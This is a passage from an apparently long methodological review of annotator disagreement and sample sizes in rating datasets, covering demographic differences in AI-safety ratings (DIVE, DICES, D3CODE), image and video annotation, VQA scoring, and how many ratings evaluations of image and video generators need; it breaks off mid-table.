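4. Count the pairs that the group flags and everyone else passes in at least half of the repetitions.

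Of the 450 bias pairs, South Asian, Latinx and Black annotators each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that everyone else passed. White annotators passed 17 that others flagged. For each type of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 pairs that men passed, and they also flagged most of the pairs that men flagged.

Some of the differences counted here are due to chance. Each ethnic group has only about six ratings per pair, so the 100 repetitions keep drawing from the same few people and can't show how six other South Asian annotators would have rated the pair. Applying the procedure to randomly formed groups of the same size would show how many such pairs to expect by chance.

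DIVE's overall averages don't describe the public of any country, because its 30 groups are about the same size. For harm to self, giving the five ethnic groups' averages equal weight produces an overall average of 0.96. Weighting them to match an imaginary population that is 60% White and 10% each of the other groups produces 0.87. This weighting corrects the mix, but the result is only as precise as a random sample of half as many people.

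Weighting also can't correct for who was willing to take part. All the annotators lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, had some education beyond school, worked on the platform Prolific and had agreed to see harmful content. People who avoid such images may judge them more severely. The group labels are also broad, since the "East Asian" group included people whom Prolific lists as Middle Eastern, and the "South Asian" group included Southeast Asians.

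### How DICES and D3CODE differ

Two earlier text datasets differ in R. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States to judge the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and excluded 19 of these people for poor work. The other 104 all judged every conversation, so K and R are equal. In the second part of DICES, which has 990 conversations, each person judged only some of them.

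Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate the offensiveness of social media comments. At least three people from each region rated every comment. The last column below shows the error that annotators would add to an average score if their strictness had a standard deviation of 0.5 in every dataset.

| Dataset | Items (N) | Annotations per item (K) | Annotators (R) | Items per person | Error from annotators |
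|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 350 | 104 | 104 | 350 | 0.049 |
| DICES-990 | 990 | 60–70 | 160 | about 400 | 0.040 |
| DIVE | 1,000 | about 32 | 637 | about 50 | 0.020 |
| D3CODE | 4,554 | at least 24 | 4,309 | about 35 | 0.008 |

DICES-350 has the most annotations per item but the fewest people. It is the best of the four for studying how opinion divides over one conversation, and for comparing conversations, because each annotator's strictness affects all the conversations equally. It is weaker for studying small groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant index in it for age or gender alone, but found 1.26 for White men and 0.54 for Asian women, with nine people in each group. The permutation test accounts for the small group sizes, but nine people are a weak basis for generalizing about either group.

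D3CODE has far more people per group, and Prabhakaran and colleagues found a significant index for six of the eight regions. The highest were 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North America. Agreement was low even within regions, with an alpha of at most 0.14, so a high index can be a ratio of two small numbers. For example, people over 50 in China and neighbouring countries had an index of 2.2, but their alpha was only 0.14 among themselves and 0.06 with everyone else.

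D3CODE has only about three annotators per region for each comment, which is little evidence of how a region views that comment. Davani and colleagues took the majority vote in each of the eight regions and calculated the standard deviation of those votes. It averaged 0.47 for comments that mention social groups and 0.41 for randomly selected ones. But even if regions did not differ and opinion was evenly split in all of them, the standard deviation would average about 0.46, because each three-person majority would be equally likely to go either way. The index for a whole region is better evidence of regional differences because it draws on thousands of comments.

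Annotators' training can matter as much as their background. In DICES-350, an expert's label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations, and in nearly all of these the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe". The reverse happened for bias in DIVE, where the policy-trained annotators passed many images that the wider pool found harmful. Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic data on the trained annotators, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from that of background.

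### The dispute over demographics

Recruiting by demographic group makes most sense if demographics help explain people's judgements. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained a language model to predict each annotator's rating from the text alone, or from the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an anonymous identifier for the annotator, or both.

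When the model was trained on other ratings by the same annotators, demographics improved its predictions slightly and annotator identifiers improved them much more. Adding demographics to identifiers made no substantial difference. For new annotators, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues then found that the apparent benefit of demographics for familiar annotators came mainly from people with a unique combination of characteristics. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about the group. Demographics did not consistently help with people who shared their profile with many others.

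The study covered only four characteristics, and all its annotators were from the United States, so it does not rule out larger differences between countries or between people with different values. In D3CODE, the most cohesive of six groups based on moral values had an index of 1.46, higher than any region's. Earlier results also conflict. *When the Majority is Wrong* found that demographics predicted ratings better than identifiers did, while *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* cites a study that found no significant gender differences in four annotation tasks.

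Demographic groups can differ clearly even when demographics only weakly predict how an individual will label an item. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of the variation within items each demographic characteristic explains. The most that any one characteristic explained was 1.7% in DICES, 2.6% in the American dataset POPQUORN and 6.2% in D3CODE.

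Even 6.2% of the variance can correspond to a large gap between groups. Suppose two equally large groups judge a comment on which opinion is evenly split overall. The variance of a yes-or-no label is then 0.25, and 6.2% of that is 0.0155. Each group's rate differs from 50% by the square root of 0.0155, which is 0.125, so about 62% of one group and 38% of the other call the comment offensive, a gap of 25 percentage points. Guessing a person's answer from their group would still be right only 62% of the time, slightly better than chance. With 1.7%, the gap would be 13 points.

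Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing each judgement into a general baseline, a shift for the person's demographic profile, and an individual remainder. Averaging n people divides the variance of the remainder by n but leaves the shared shift unchanged. In the 62/38 example, the remainder has a variance of 0.235 for one person, 15 times the variance due to group (0.0155). When 100 people from one group are averaged, the remainder's variance falls to 0.002, so the group difference accounts for most of the variance.

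Their experiments with language models fit this account. Adding demographic profiles to the prompts left accuracy for individual annotators at about 59%, but reduced the mean squared error for each group's average from 0.263 to 0.230, and for the whole pool's average from 0.191 to 0.132. Some of this improvement may come simply from making the models' answers more varied. A model that sees only the text tends to give the same answer for every annotator, so its average tends towards 0 or 1. Almost any information that varied its answers could bring that average closer to the human annotators' average.

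The two studies therefore answer different questions. Demographics are a poor substitute for knowing an individual's past judgements, and one person can't represent a group, but an unbalanced pool of annotators can shift the average.

### What group estimates for each item would cost

DIVE paid $22.50 for about 50 pairs, or $0.45 per annotation, before platform fees. If a group is evenly split on whether an image is harmful, it takes about 96 annotations from that group to estimate the share who find it harmful to within 10 percentage points. The table applies this to every group and 1,000 images.

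| Groups | Annotations per image | Cost per image | Cost for 1,000 images | Cost with a 20-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no breakdown) | 96 | $43 | $43,200 | $10,800 |
| 2 (gender) | 192 | $86 | $86,400 | $21,600 |
| 5 (ethnicity) | 480 | $216 | $216,000 | $54,000 |
| 30 (all combinations) | 2,880 | $1,296 | $1,296,000 | $324,000 |

DIVE's 32 annotations per image cost about $14. With 30 groups and a 10-point margin of error for each, the project would need 57,600 annotators if each judged 50 images. The margin is larger when comparing two groups, because both estimates contain error. With 96 annotations from each group, the margin for the difference is 14 points.

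Averages over the whole dataset are much easier to estimate. With about 127 people in each of DIVE's ethnic groups, differences in strictness cause an error of about 0.04 in a group's average rating, again assuming a standard deviation of 0.5. For one of the 30 smaller groups, with about 21 people, the error is 0.11.

Multilevel models fall between these two extremes by using a group's ratings of other items to improve the estimate for one item. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted such models to about 101,000 DICES judgements from 252 people. In simplified form, each judgement is

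rating = overall level + annotator + conversation + demographic effects + error

The separate terms for annotators and conversations keep a strict annotator or an extreme conversation from looking like a group difference. The models can also include interactions between characteristics. Homan and colleagues found little difference between ethnic groups when they held other factors constant, but strong interactions between ethnicity and gender. For example, East Asian women's odds of giving an "unsafe" rating were about half those of White men.

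These models estimate a group's general tendency. To estimate its view of a particular conversation, a researcher has to add a separate group effect for each conversation. The model then pulls each of these effects towards the group's overall average. The weight on the group's own ratings of the item is

n / (n + σ² / τ²)

where n is the number of group members who rated the item, σ² is the variance of individual ratings, and τ² is how much the group's difference from other people varies between items. Suppose σ² is 1 and τ² is 0.1. A group usually rates images 0.1 points higher than other people, but its five members who rated one image scored it 0.9 points higher. The weight is 5/15, so the estimate is 0.1 + 0.8/3, or 0.37 points. With a single rating per group, as in DIVE's 30 groups, the weight would be only 1/11.

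When an item has few ratings, a multilevel model pulls the estimated gap between groups toward their usual difference. This limits the effect of chance, but it can hide strong reactions to unusual items. In one DICES conversation, a user writes "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of the Black annotators, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the White annotators. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference. With 23 Black and 25 White annotators, the margin of error for the 34-point gap is about 27 points. If only two or three people from each group had rated the conversation, a multilevel model would have reduced the gap to little more than the groups' usual difference.

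Letting group effects vary by topic is a compromise, because the model then estimates them mainly from similar items. DIVE has at least 50 pairs for each combination of topic and harm, which gives about 320 ratings per ethnic group. If those ratings were independent, they would be enough to estimate a group's share of "harmful" judgements on a topic to within about 5 percentage points. The real margin is wider because the same people rated several of the images.

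## What changes when the item is an image or a video?

Most of the experiments so far used text, which leaves out details. Readers of the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog" can't tell whether the man is a hunter, and those who make different assumptions may choose different labels. A photograph might show whether he is, but it also shows many things that aren't in the caption, and people can disagree about those.

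### The same statement with a caption and with a photograph

*In the Eye of the Beholder* tested this with a dataset called VariNLI-VE. Each of its 225 items has a hypothesis, a caption from SNLI and the photograph that the caption describes. Five annotators decided whether the caption made the hypothesis true, false or neither. Later, the same five people judged the hypothesis again, this time from the photograph. They gave a short reason for each label and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

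The photographs did not clearly reduce disagreement. Average entropy was 0.47 bits with captions and 0.54 bits with photographs, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.15. Individual items changed much more than the average.

| Change from caption to photograph | Items |
|---|---|
| Disagreement increased | 85 |
| Disagreement decreased | 63 |
| Same entropy, but a different split | 22 |
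| Everyone switched to the same new label | 27 |
| No change in the label distribution | 28 |

The paper describes disagreement as "restructured" in the first three rows, which cover 170 items. One hypothesis is that a hunter is posing with his dog. All five annotators chose "neither" with the caption about the man, the gun and the dog. With the photograph, two still chose "neither", two chose "false" because the man was shooting, not posing, and one chose "true" because the man was hunting. The annotators seem to have based their answers on different parts of the picture.

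The explanations show changes in reasoning that the labels do not. The 170 items have 850 pairs of explanations, each pair written by one person. In 157 pairs, the person kept the same label but gave a different reason. In another 14, the person changed the label but gave the same reason. For example, one annotator chose "neither" for a caption because the scene could be in Colorado, then "false" for the photograph because nothing showed that it was. That change probably reflects inconsistent use of the labels.

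Seeing the photograph did not make people noticeably more confident. For both captions and photographs, average confidence was about 5.4 on unanimous items and 4.7 on 3–2 splits. Many of the people who disagreed were therefore fairly sure of their answers.

### How much of the change could be chance

With only five annotations per version, some items' labels would appear to change even if the photograph made no difference. The table shows what would happen if two independent groups of five labelled the same item.

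| True split for both groups | Chance that disagreement looks restructured | Average total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 36% | 0.08 |
| 90/10 | 54% | 0.13 |
| 80/20 | 68% | 0.19 |
| 50/50 | 75% | 0.25 |
| VariNLI-VE (observed) | 76% | 0.48 |

The figure of 170 items is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. However, most items were not evenly split, and 105 of the captions had unanimous labels. If the caption votes matched the population shares exactly, two new groups of five would produce apparent restructuring in about 87 items by chance. Using the same five people for both versions should reduce chance differences but not remove them. If each person repeated 90% of their labels, at least one label would still change in 41% of items.

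The total variation is harder to explain by chance. Its average of 0.48 is almost twice what an even two-way split would produce and is also above the 0.35 expected from an even three-way split. Annotators also changed at least half of their labels, while the crowdworkers in Abercrombie and colleagues' study changed about a quarter of theirs when they relabelled the same contentious texts. The photographs almost certainly changed many judgements, but five votes are too few to show reliably which items drew more disagreement and which drew less.

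The paper's stability checks support this reading. One check removes a single person's votes from both versions of each item. The average total variation stays at 0.49 and the entropy difference at about 0.07, so the averages don't depend on any one person's votes. But the other four votes still come from the original group, so the check doesn't show how five new people would vote.

The other check excludes the three annotators who also wrote the paper. Average entropy is then 0.467 bits for captions and 0.469 for photographs, so the gap almost disappears, while total variation remains 0.49. The slight evidence that photographs increase disagreement therefore depends on those three annotators' votes. A more direct test would be to have some annotators label the same caption twice, which would show how much they change their minds without a photograph.

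The high rate of change also reflects how the researchers chose the items. All the captions originally had the label "neither". For two-thirds of the items, the researchers picked photographs that an earlier project had labelled "true" or "false". Labels for ordinary pairs of captions and photographs would probably change less.

The researchers also tested 13 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Accuracy against the majority label was 70% to 91% with captions but 45% to 62% with photographs. The models did worst when the photograph made the hypothesis false, with accuracy between 4% and 42%. Most captions had the majority label "neither", so the difference in accuracy partly reflects a different mix of labels. But on the 81 items whose photographs had that majority label, every model did worse with the photograph, by 12 to 42 percentage points.

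The models' predictions were also further from the human label distributions with photographs than with captions. Total variation distance ranged from 0.39 to 0.56 with photographs and from 0.19 to 0.34 with captions. Sampling error in the five votes inflates both sets of figures, but it probably doesn't explain the gap, because human entropy was similar in the two versions. The researchers used token probabilities, which are often too extreme, and these small models may not represent the strongest current ones.

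### Visual question answering with ten answers per question

In visual question answering, a person or model answers a question about an image in their own words. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected about 760,000 questions and had ten people answer each one. They wanted several answers because more than one can be right (the same object might be called "white", "tan" or "off-white") and because people sometimes contradict each other. Each person also answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether they thought their answer was correct.

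If n people gave the same answer as the model, the model's score for that question is

score = min(n / 3, 1)

The official code adjusts the score by leaving out each of the ten people in turn and averaging the ten results, as VQA's *Results Format Overview* describes. This makes the scores comparable with human accuracy, since a person's answer can only be checked against the other nine. If three people gave the model's answer, it scores 1 in the seven rounds that include all three and 2/3 in the three rounds that leave one of them out, for an average of 90%.

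| People who gave the model's answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0% | 30% | 60% | 90% | 100% |

Minority answers therefore earn partial credit. An answer that 20% of people would give scores 56% on average. But the score hardly distinguishes between common answers. An answer that 40% of people would give averages 90%, and one that 60% would give averages 99%. If people split six to four between "yes" and "no", both answers get full credit. *Visual Question Answering* (2016) found that more than 13% of yes-or-no questions in the dataset had more than three votes on each side. A model that always answered "yes" would score 71% on yes-or-no questions.

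Other questions have no answer that can earn full marks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) reports that for 59% of "why" questions, no answer came from more than two people. The survey concludes that the metric counts every answer to these questions as wrong. But under the official rule, an answer that two people gave still earns 60%, which is the most that even a perfect model could score on these questions.

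The rule also ignores similarity in meaning, so it treats "plane" and "Boeing" as unrelated, although it removes differences in capital letters, articles and most punctuation. In *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018) propose dividing the votes for the model's answer by the votes for the most common answer. The most common answer then always scores 100%, and the minority answer on the question that split six to four would score 67%. They also merge answers whose words have similar meanings, as measured by a language model. Agrawal and colleagues had avoided this kind of measure because it often groups words that should stay separate, such as "left" and "right".

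Free-form answers also make disagreement look larger than it is. Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, asked crowdworkers why the ten answers to each of about 45,000 questions differed. Five workers reviewed each question, and each could choose several reasons. The figures below count a reason if at least two workers chose it.

| Reason | Share of questions |
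|---|---|
| The question and image allow more than one interpretation | 81% |
| Answers differ in their level of detail | 73% |
| Answers are synonyms | 68% |
| Someone gave a careless answer to a simple question | 1% |

The entropy of the raw answers therefore reflects differences in both wording and judgement. The workers inferred these reasons from the answers without asking the people who gave them, so the percentages are rough. *VQA Therapy* (2023) instead marks the part of the image that each answer refers to, which can show whether people gave different answers because they were looking at different objects.

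Agreement also varies with the source of the images. About a third of the questions in Bhattacharya and colleagues' study came from VQA 2.0, an updated version of the original dataset, which uses ordinary photographs from an image collection. The rest came from VizWiz, in which blind people photographed something and asked about it. Poor image quality contributed to different answers for 24% of the VizWiz questions and 3% of the VQA 2.0 questions. Jolly and colleagues found that all ten people gave the same answer to 33% of questions in VQA 2.0 and 3% in VizWiz.

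### Comparing models with people's answers

A model can score well on visual question answering without reproducing the spread of human answers. *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement* (Lan, Frassinelli and Plank, 2024) compared two models on questions from VQA 2.0 that had received at least two different answers. BEiT3 was much more accurate than the older LXMERT, scoring 84% against 67%, but the two models' total variation distances from the human distribution were almost the same, at 0.44 and 0.45. Smoothing both models' predictions to match people more closely reduced these distances to 0.34 and 0.35.

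Lan and colleagues weighted each answer in their "human distribution" by the average confidence of the people who gave it, not by the share of people who gave it. Suppose nine people answer "green", one answers "yellow", and all ten are sure. The vote shares are 90% and 10%, but both answers have the same average confidence, so the distribution becomes 50/50. A model that predicted the vote shares perfectly would be 0.40 away from it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well either model predicts the share of people who would give each answer.

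*Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies the usual score for a model's answer by the average confidence of the people who gave that answer. If four people give an answer and all say "maybe", the score falls from 100% to 50%. The score then reflects both votes and confidence, but a low score could mean either that few people gave the answer or that those who did were unsure.

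Image classification is simpler to compare because everyone chooses from the same list of labels. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) tested eight image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each with about 51 annotations. On 50.4% of the photographs, all eight models assigned the same label but the annotators disagreed. Singh and Pakrashi describe these as cases where people see ambiguity that the models do not capture.

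Much of that figure may come from occasional mistakes. A photograph counts as disputed if even one of its 51 annotators disagrees with the rest. If every photograph were clear but each annotator had a 2% chance of clicking the wrong label, all 51 would agree only 36% of the time, which is the rate Singh and Pakrashi observed. Correlations are more informative because they account for how divided people were. Across CIFAR-10H and a dataset of facial expressions, the correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human entropy ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. The models tended to be less certain about disputed images, but not reliably enough to identify them.

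### TikTok videos and model size

There is less evidence about video. *Rethinking Ground Truth* used PoliTok-DE, a collection of TikTok posts about the 2024 state election in Saxony, Germany. Annotators answered five yes-or-no questions about each of 300 posts that the platform had removed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 for whether a post was political and 0.74 for whether it concerned Saxony. For the other three questions, it was below the common threshold of 0.667.

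The researchers ran each model from two families, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL, five times per post and compared its share of "yes" answers with the annotators' share. For the three contested questions, the table shows the squared difference between these shares, averaged over posts, so lower is better. This is half the Brier score defined earlier because it includes only the "yes" label.

| Question | Alpha | Gemma 12B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B |
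|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the post intolerant? | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Is it mainly meant to amuse or provoke? | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Does it encourage reflection? | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model matched people clearly better than the 27-billion-parameter one on two questions and about equally well on the third. Among the Qwen models, the largest was best on two of the three questions, so smaller models had no consistent advantage. A larger model is therefore not always better at predicting disagreement, but these results don't establish that medium-sized models are better in general.

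None of the models did especially well. A model that answered 50/50 to every post would score at most 0.25, and the larger Gemma model scored worse than that on two questions. The smaller model's advantage on intolerance might have little to do with disagreement. If the larger model called too many posts intolerant, it would be wrong even about posts on which everyone agreed.

The study can't rule this out because it divided the data by question, not by post, and a question's alpha doesn't show which posts people dispute. Grouping posts by the entropy of their labels would test more directly whether a model recognises disagreement, but this requires enough annotations per post. The study covers a single dataset and models from early 2025, which are now several generations old.

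With video, people and models may also receive different evidence. The models received a limited number of still frames, at most about one per second, along with information such as hashtags. Neither model family accepts audio, so a sarcastic tone of voice could change a viewer's answer but not the model's. People watching the same video may also base their answers on different moments, much as the annotators of the hunting photograph focused on different details.

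### Causes of disagreement in generated images

A generated image can also have flaws that photographs and written text don't have. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,372 comments that DIVE's 637 annotators left while rating how harmful generated images were. The comments show several ways that people answering the same question about harm can be judging different things.

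Some annotators treated poor picture quality as harm. The instructions didn't mention quality, but annotators often called distorted faces or misplaced body parts disturbing. They didn't all interpret such flaws the same way. One annotator wrote that an image was harmless and the man just had "a bit of a distorted face". Another thought a distorted face in a different image was a sign of pain.

The instructions told annotators to focus on the image, but some judged the prompt together with it. Some reacted to what the prompt's author seemed to want. One commented, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Others thought an image was more harmful because it didn't match its prompt. Two people can therefore agree about both the prompt and the image but still give different ratings because only one of them counts the prompt.

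The prompt can also change how people interpret an image. One image came from a prompt asking for red paint over a sleeping man. Many annotators called it violent, and several commented that people would take the paint for blood without the description. People who see the image online probably won't see the prompt, so ratings of the image and prompt together may not predict how the public would react to the image alone. Annotators also made up stories to fill in missing context, such as what had happened to an animal lying on a road.

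Finally, an obvious type of harm can distract annotators from a less obvious one. Wang and colleagues found that nudity sometimes seemed to outweigh stereotypes or violence in the same image. They suggest asking annotators for both a primary and a secondary type of harm.

The comments show that these causes exist but not how common they are. Commenting was optional, only 17% of ratings came with a comment, and a third of the annotators never left one. People may also have been more likely to comment on strange or upsetting images. An experiment could measure the causes by showing some annotators the image alone and others the image with its prompt, or by asking people to rate versions of an image with and without distortions.

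Adding annotators does not solve the problem if many of them treat distortion as harm. A newer image generator could then appear safer than an older one only because it draws faces better. Asking annotators separate questions about quality, the prompt and harm may help, but Wang and colleagues doubt that people can fully separate quality from safety. They suggest dealing with the overlap when analysing the labels. For example, researchers could collect a separate quality rating for each image, then compare the harm ratings of images of similar quality.

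## How many ratings do evaluations of image and video generators use, and are they enough?

Researchers who compare image or video generators usually ask people how good the outputs look and how well they match their prompts. They often collect three annotations per item, whereas the standard for testing television pictures sets a minimum of 15 viewers. Three annotations can be enough to rank generators if the test has many prompts and many annotators, but they are too few to score individual images.

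### Mean opinion scores and side-by-side choices

A mean opinion score is the average of an item's annotations, usually on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). In a side-by-side test, annotators see two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one. *Q-Eval-100K* (Zhang, Kou and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset of ratings for generated images and videos, describes side-by-side choices as easier and more precise, and mean opinion scores as more versatile.

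Both formats hide disagreement. A mean opinion score is an average, so it doesn't show how much people disagreed. Averages near the ends of the scale leave less room for disagreement, because the variance of ratings from 1 to 5 with average m can't exceed (m − 1)(5 − m). This limit is 4 when the average is 3, but 0.76 when it is 4.8.

A side-by-side test records which output each person preferred, but not by how much. The two formats can therefore favour different images, as in this example with five annotators:

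| | Three annotators | Two annotators | Mean opinion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Image B | 3 | 5 | 3.8 |

Image A wins the side-by-side vote 3–2, but image B has the higher mean opinion score because the two people who prefer B do so strongly. Neither the vote nor the mean scores show that a minority strongly prefers B.

Side-by-side results also depend on the comparison image. An image can win because it is good or because the other one is poor, as Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*. They had annotators rate each image separately, partly because models used for comparison soon become outdated. Ku, Li and colleagues (2023) did the same in *ImagenHub*, a standardised evaluation of about 30 image models, so that they could reuse old results when adding new models.

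Mean opinion scores from different studies are not fully comparable. In *The Influence of Subjects and Environment on Audiovisual Subjective Tests* (Pinson, Janowski and colleagues, 2012), six laboratories showed the same 60 video clips to people in ten settings. People using a tablet in a French cafeteria gave scores that were on average 0.47 points higher than those from people using a monitor in a separate French laboratory. The two groups still ranked the clips similarly, with a correlation of 0.96. A new model could therefore score higher than an old one only because its annotators were more generous. Having the new annotators also rate some of the old model's images would show how their standards differ.

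### The television standard of at least 15 viewers

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology, has published standards for testing picture quality since the 1970s. Its current standard, *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), known as BT.500, sets a minimum of 15 viewers unless the chosen test method specifies another number. The number needed depends on the test's sensitivity and reliability and on the size of the difference researchers expect. Exploratory studies may use fewer than 15 viewers but should be labelled "informal".

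According to Pinson and colleagues, support for using 15 viewers comes from an analysis of simulated data and five real datasets. They tested this number by drawing random groups of 5, 9, 15 and 24 viewers from their six largest datasets and correlating the groups' average scores. Correlations rose with each increase in group size, and with 24 viewers they were always at least 0.96. Pinson and colleagues recommend 24 viewers, or about 35 in public places, where distractions make small differences harder to detect. They extrapolated the figure of 35 from their finding that 22 viewers in public did about as well as 15 in a laboratory. *Confidence Interval Estimators for MOS Values* (2018) cites 24 and 35 as the ITU's minimums for audiovisual tests.

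Pinson's *History of ITU-T Rec. P.910 and P.913* (2025) explains that BT.500 focuses on the needs of broadcasters, while another standard, P.910, suits most modern video systems. The ITU approved a new edition of P.910, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications*, in July 2026.

Unlike most evaluations of generators, these tests usually have few items. BT.500 allows as few as two images when a fault affects most pictures similarly, and sets a minimum of four when the effect depends on the content. Often every viewer sees all the items, so K and R are equal, and the minimum of 15 applies to both the number of people and the number of annotations per item. An evaluation with 1,000 images and three annotations each has fewer annotations per item but may involve many more people.

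### How the ITU screens viewers

Under BT.500, researchers should generally test viewers' eyesight and colour vision before a session. They also discard the ratings of about five practice items at the start. After the test, they can remove unreliable viewers with the following procedure:

1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores for each item.
2. For each viewer, count the scores that are at least two standard deviations above the mean (P) or below it (Q). If an item's scores are far from normally distributed, use √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations instead.
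3. Reject the viewer if P + Q is more than 5% of their scores and |P − Q| / (P + Q) is below 0.3.

Suppose a viewer rates 100 items and gives eight extreme scores. If five are high and three are low, the second ratio is 0.25 and the researchers reject the viewer. If seven are high and one is low, the ratio is 0.75 and they keep the viewer. The procedure therefore removes erratic viewers but keeps those who are consistently strict or generous.

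The ITU's procedure for rejecting annotators doesn't work with the small numbers of annotations per item that are common in evaluations of generators. One score among K can be at most (K − 1)/√K standard deviations from their mean, which is 1.15 for three annotations and 1.79 for five. The procedure's threshold is two, so it never rejects anyone when there are five or fewer annotations. The ITU intends it for panels of fewer than about 20 non-experts. Even then, *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (2020) found that it identifies only some of the outliers when there are many.

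For crowdsourced tests, BT.500 includes a method that reduces the influence of unreliable viewers without rejecting them. It estimates each viewer's bias (how far their scores are, overall, from the average) and inconsistency (σ, how much their scores vary around the average after the bias is subtracted). It then weights each viewer's corrected scores by 1/σ², so a viewer with twice the σ counts a quarter as much. Carelessness and unusual taste both increase σ, so the method can't separate them.

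Pinson and colleagues avoided automatic screening because it can remove people with genuine differences of opinion. They excluded only one person, who had rated the content of the programmes instead of their picture and sound quality. In one dataset, they kept two colour-blind viewers, whose ratings correlated with the average scores at 0.77 and 0.83.

### What evaluations of generators report

Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, most of them from computer-vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Only 20 included a human evaluation. Of these, 18 gave the number of images or prompts, but only four gave the number of annotations per item, and none reported how well annotators agreed. Many used fewer than 100 items per model. Reporting may have improved since then.

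Among later datasets, VideoFeedback has one annotation per item, RichHF has three and AIGIQA-20k has 21, calculated from totals in a comparison by Zhang and colleagues. The table shows the designs of three evaluations in more detail.

| Evaluation | Items | Annotations per item (K) | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otani and colleagues, ordinary captions | 1,000 captions, with images from four models and real photographs | 3 | 148 |
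| Otani and colleagues, difficult prompts | 200 prompts, with images from four models | 3 | 40 |
| ImagenHub | 102 to 197 per task, for seven tasks | 3 | 3 per model |
| Q-Eval-100K, training set | 80,000 images and videos | at least 3 | more than 200 in the whole dataset |
| Q-Eval-100K, test set | 20,000 images and videos | at least 12 | as above |

The numbers for Q-Eval-100K apply separately to visual quality and to how well the output matches the prompt.

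Google's evaluation of its image generator Imagen 3 was also large, with 366,569 ratings from 3,225 annotators, or about 114 per annotator. With so many annotators, a few unusually strict ones would have little effect on the result. But these totals don't show how many ratings each image or comparison received.

### Ranking models

For ranking models, the number of items usually matters more than the number of annotations per item. Otani and colleagues found that ranking their four models consistently on ordinary captions took more than 500 items. With fewer, the order could easily change depending on which items were sampled.

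The variance formula for an average score shows why. Suppose ratings of the same image have a standard deviation of one point, and the images' true averages also have a standard deviation of one point. Suppose also that each model is tested on its own random sample of images and each annotation comes from a different person. The table gives the resulting 95% margin of error for the difference between two models' average scores.

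| Images per model | Annotations per image | Annotations per model | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 300 | ±0.32 |
| 100 | 15 | 1,500 | ±0.29 |
| 500 | 3 | 1,500 | ±0.14 |
| 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 | ±0.10 |

Going from three to 15 annotations per image hardly reduces the margin of error, but spreading the same 1,500 annotations over 500 images halves it. Using the same prompts for both models would reduce it further, because a difficult prompt lowers both scores. One annotation per image does best here only because the calculation treats images as free. The cost rule favours more annotations per item when the items themselves are expensive, as videos can be.

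The number of images needed depends on how much the models differ, so 500 is not a general minimum. Under the assumptions in the table, with three annotations per image, it takes about 115 images per model to distinguish models that differ by 0.3 points, and about 4,100 if they differ by 0.05. Two leading generators may well differ by less than the four models in this study, which date from 2022 or earlier.

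The evaluation by Otani and colleagues is well suited to ranking. Its 15,000 annotations on ordinary captions cost only about $750 before platform fees, at $0.05 per task. The 148 annotators averaged about 101 tasks each, so no small group determined the results.

In ImagenHub, Ku and colleagues assigned three people to each model, so a model's score depends heavily on how strict those three are. They rated images at 0, 0.5 or 1 for quality and for consistency with the prompt or other inputs. If annotators' strictness has a standard deviation of 0.125 on this scale (equivalent to 0.5 on a five-point scale), the difference between the scores of two models rated by different trios has a margin of error of about 0.20 from strictness alone. Adding images would not reduce it. The margin may be smaller in practice because Ku and colleagues trained the annotators and gave them a detailed checklist.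 They also found that 83% of the rankings in earlier papers agreed with their own, which suggests that three people can often detect the larger differences.

The choice of annotators can matter more than their number. In a pilot by Otani and colleagues, three people rated each of 100 generated images and 100 photographs for how real they looked. The researchers repeated the ratings with different requirements for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

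| Requirements | Krippendorff's alpha | Generated images | Photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with a good approval record | 0.11 | 3.81 | 4.78 | 0.97 |
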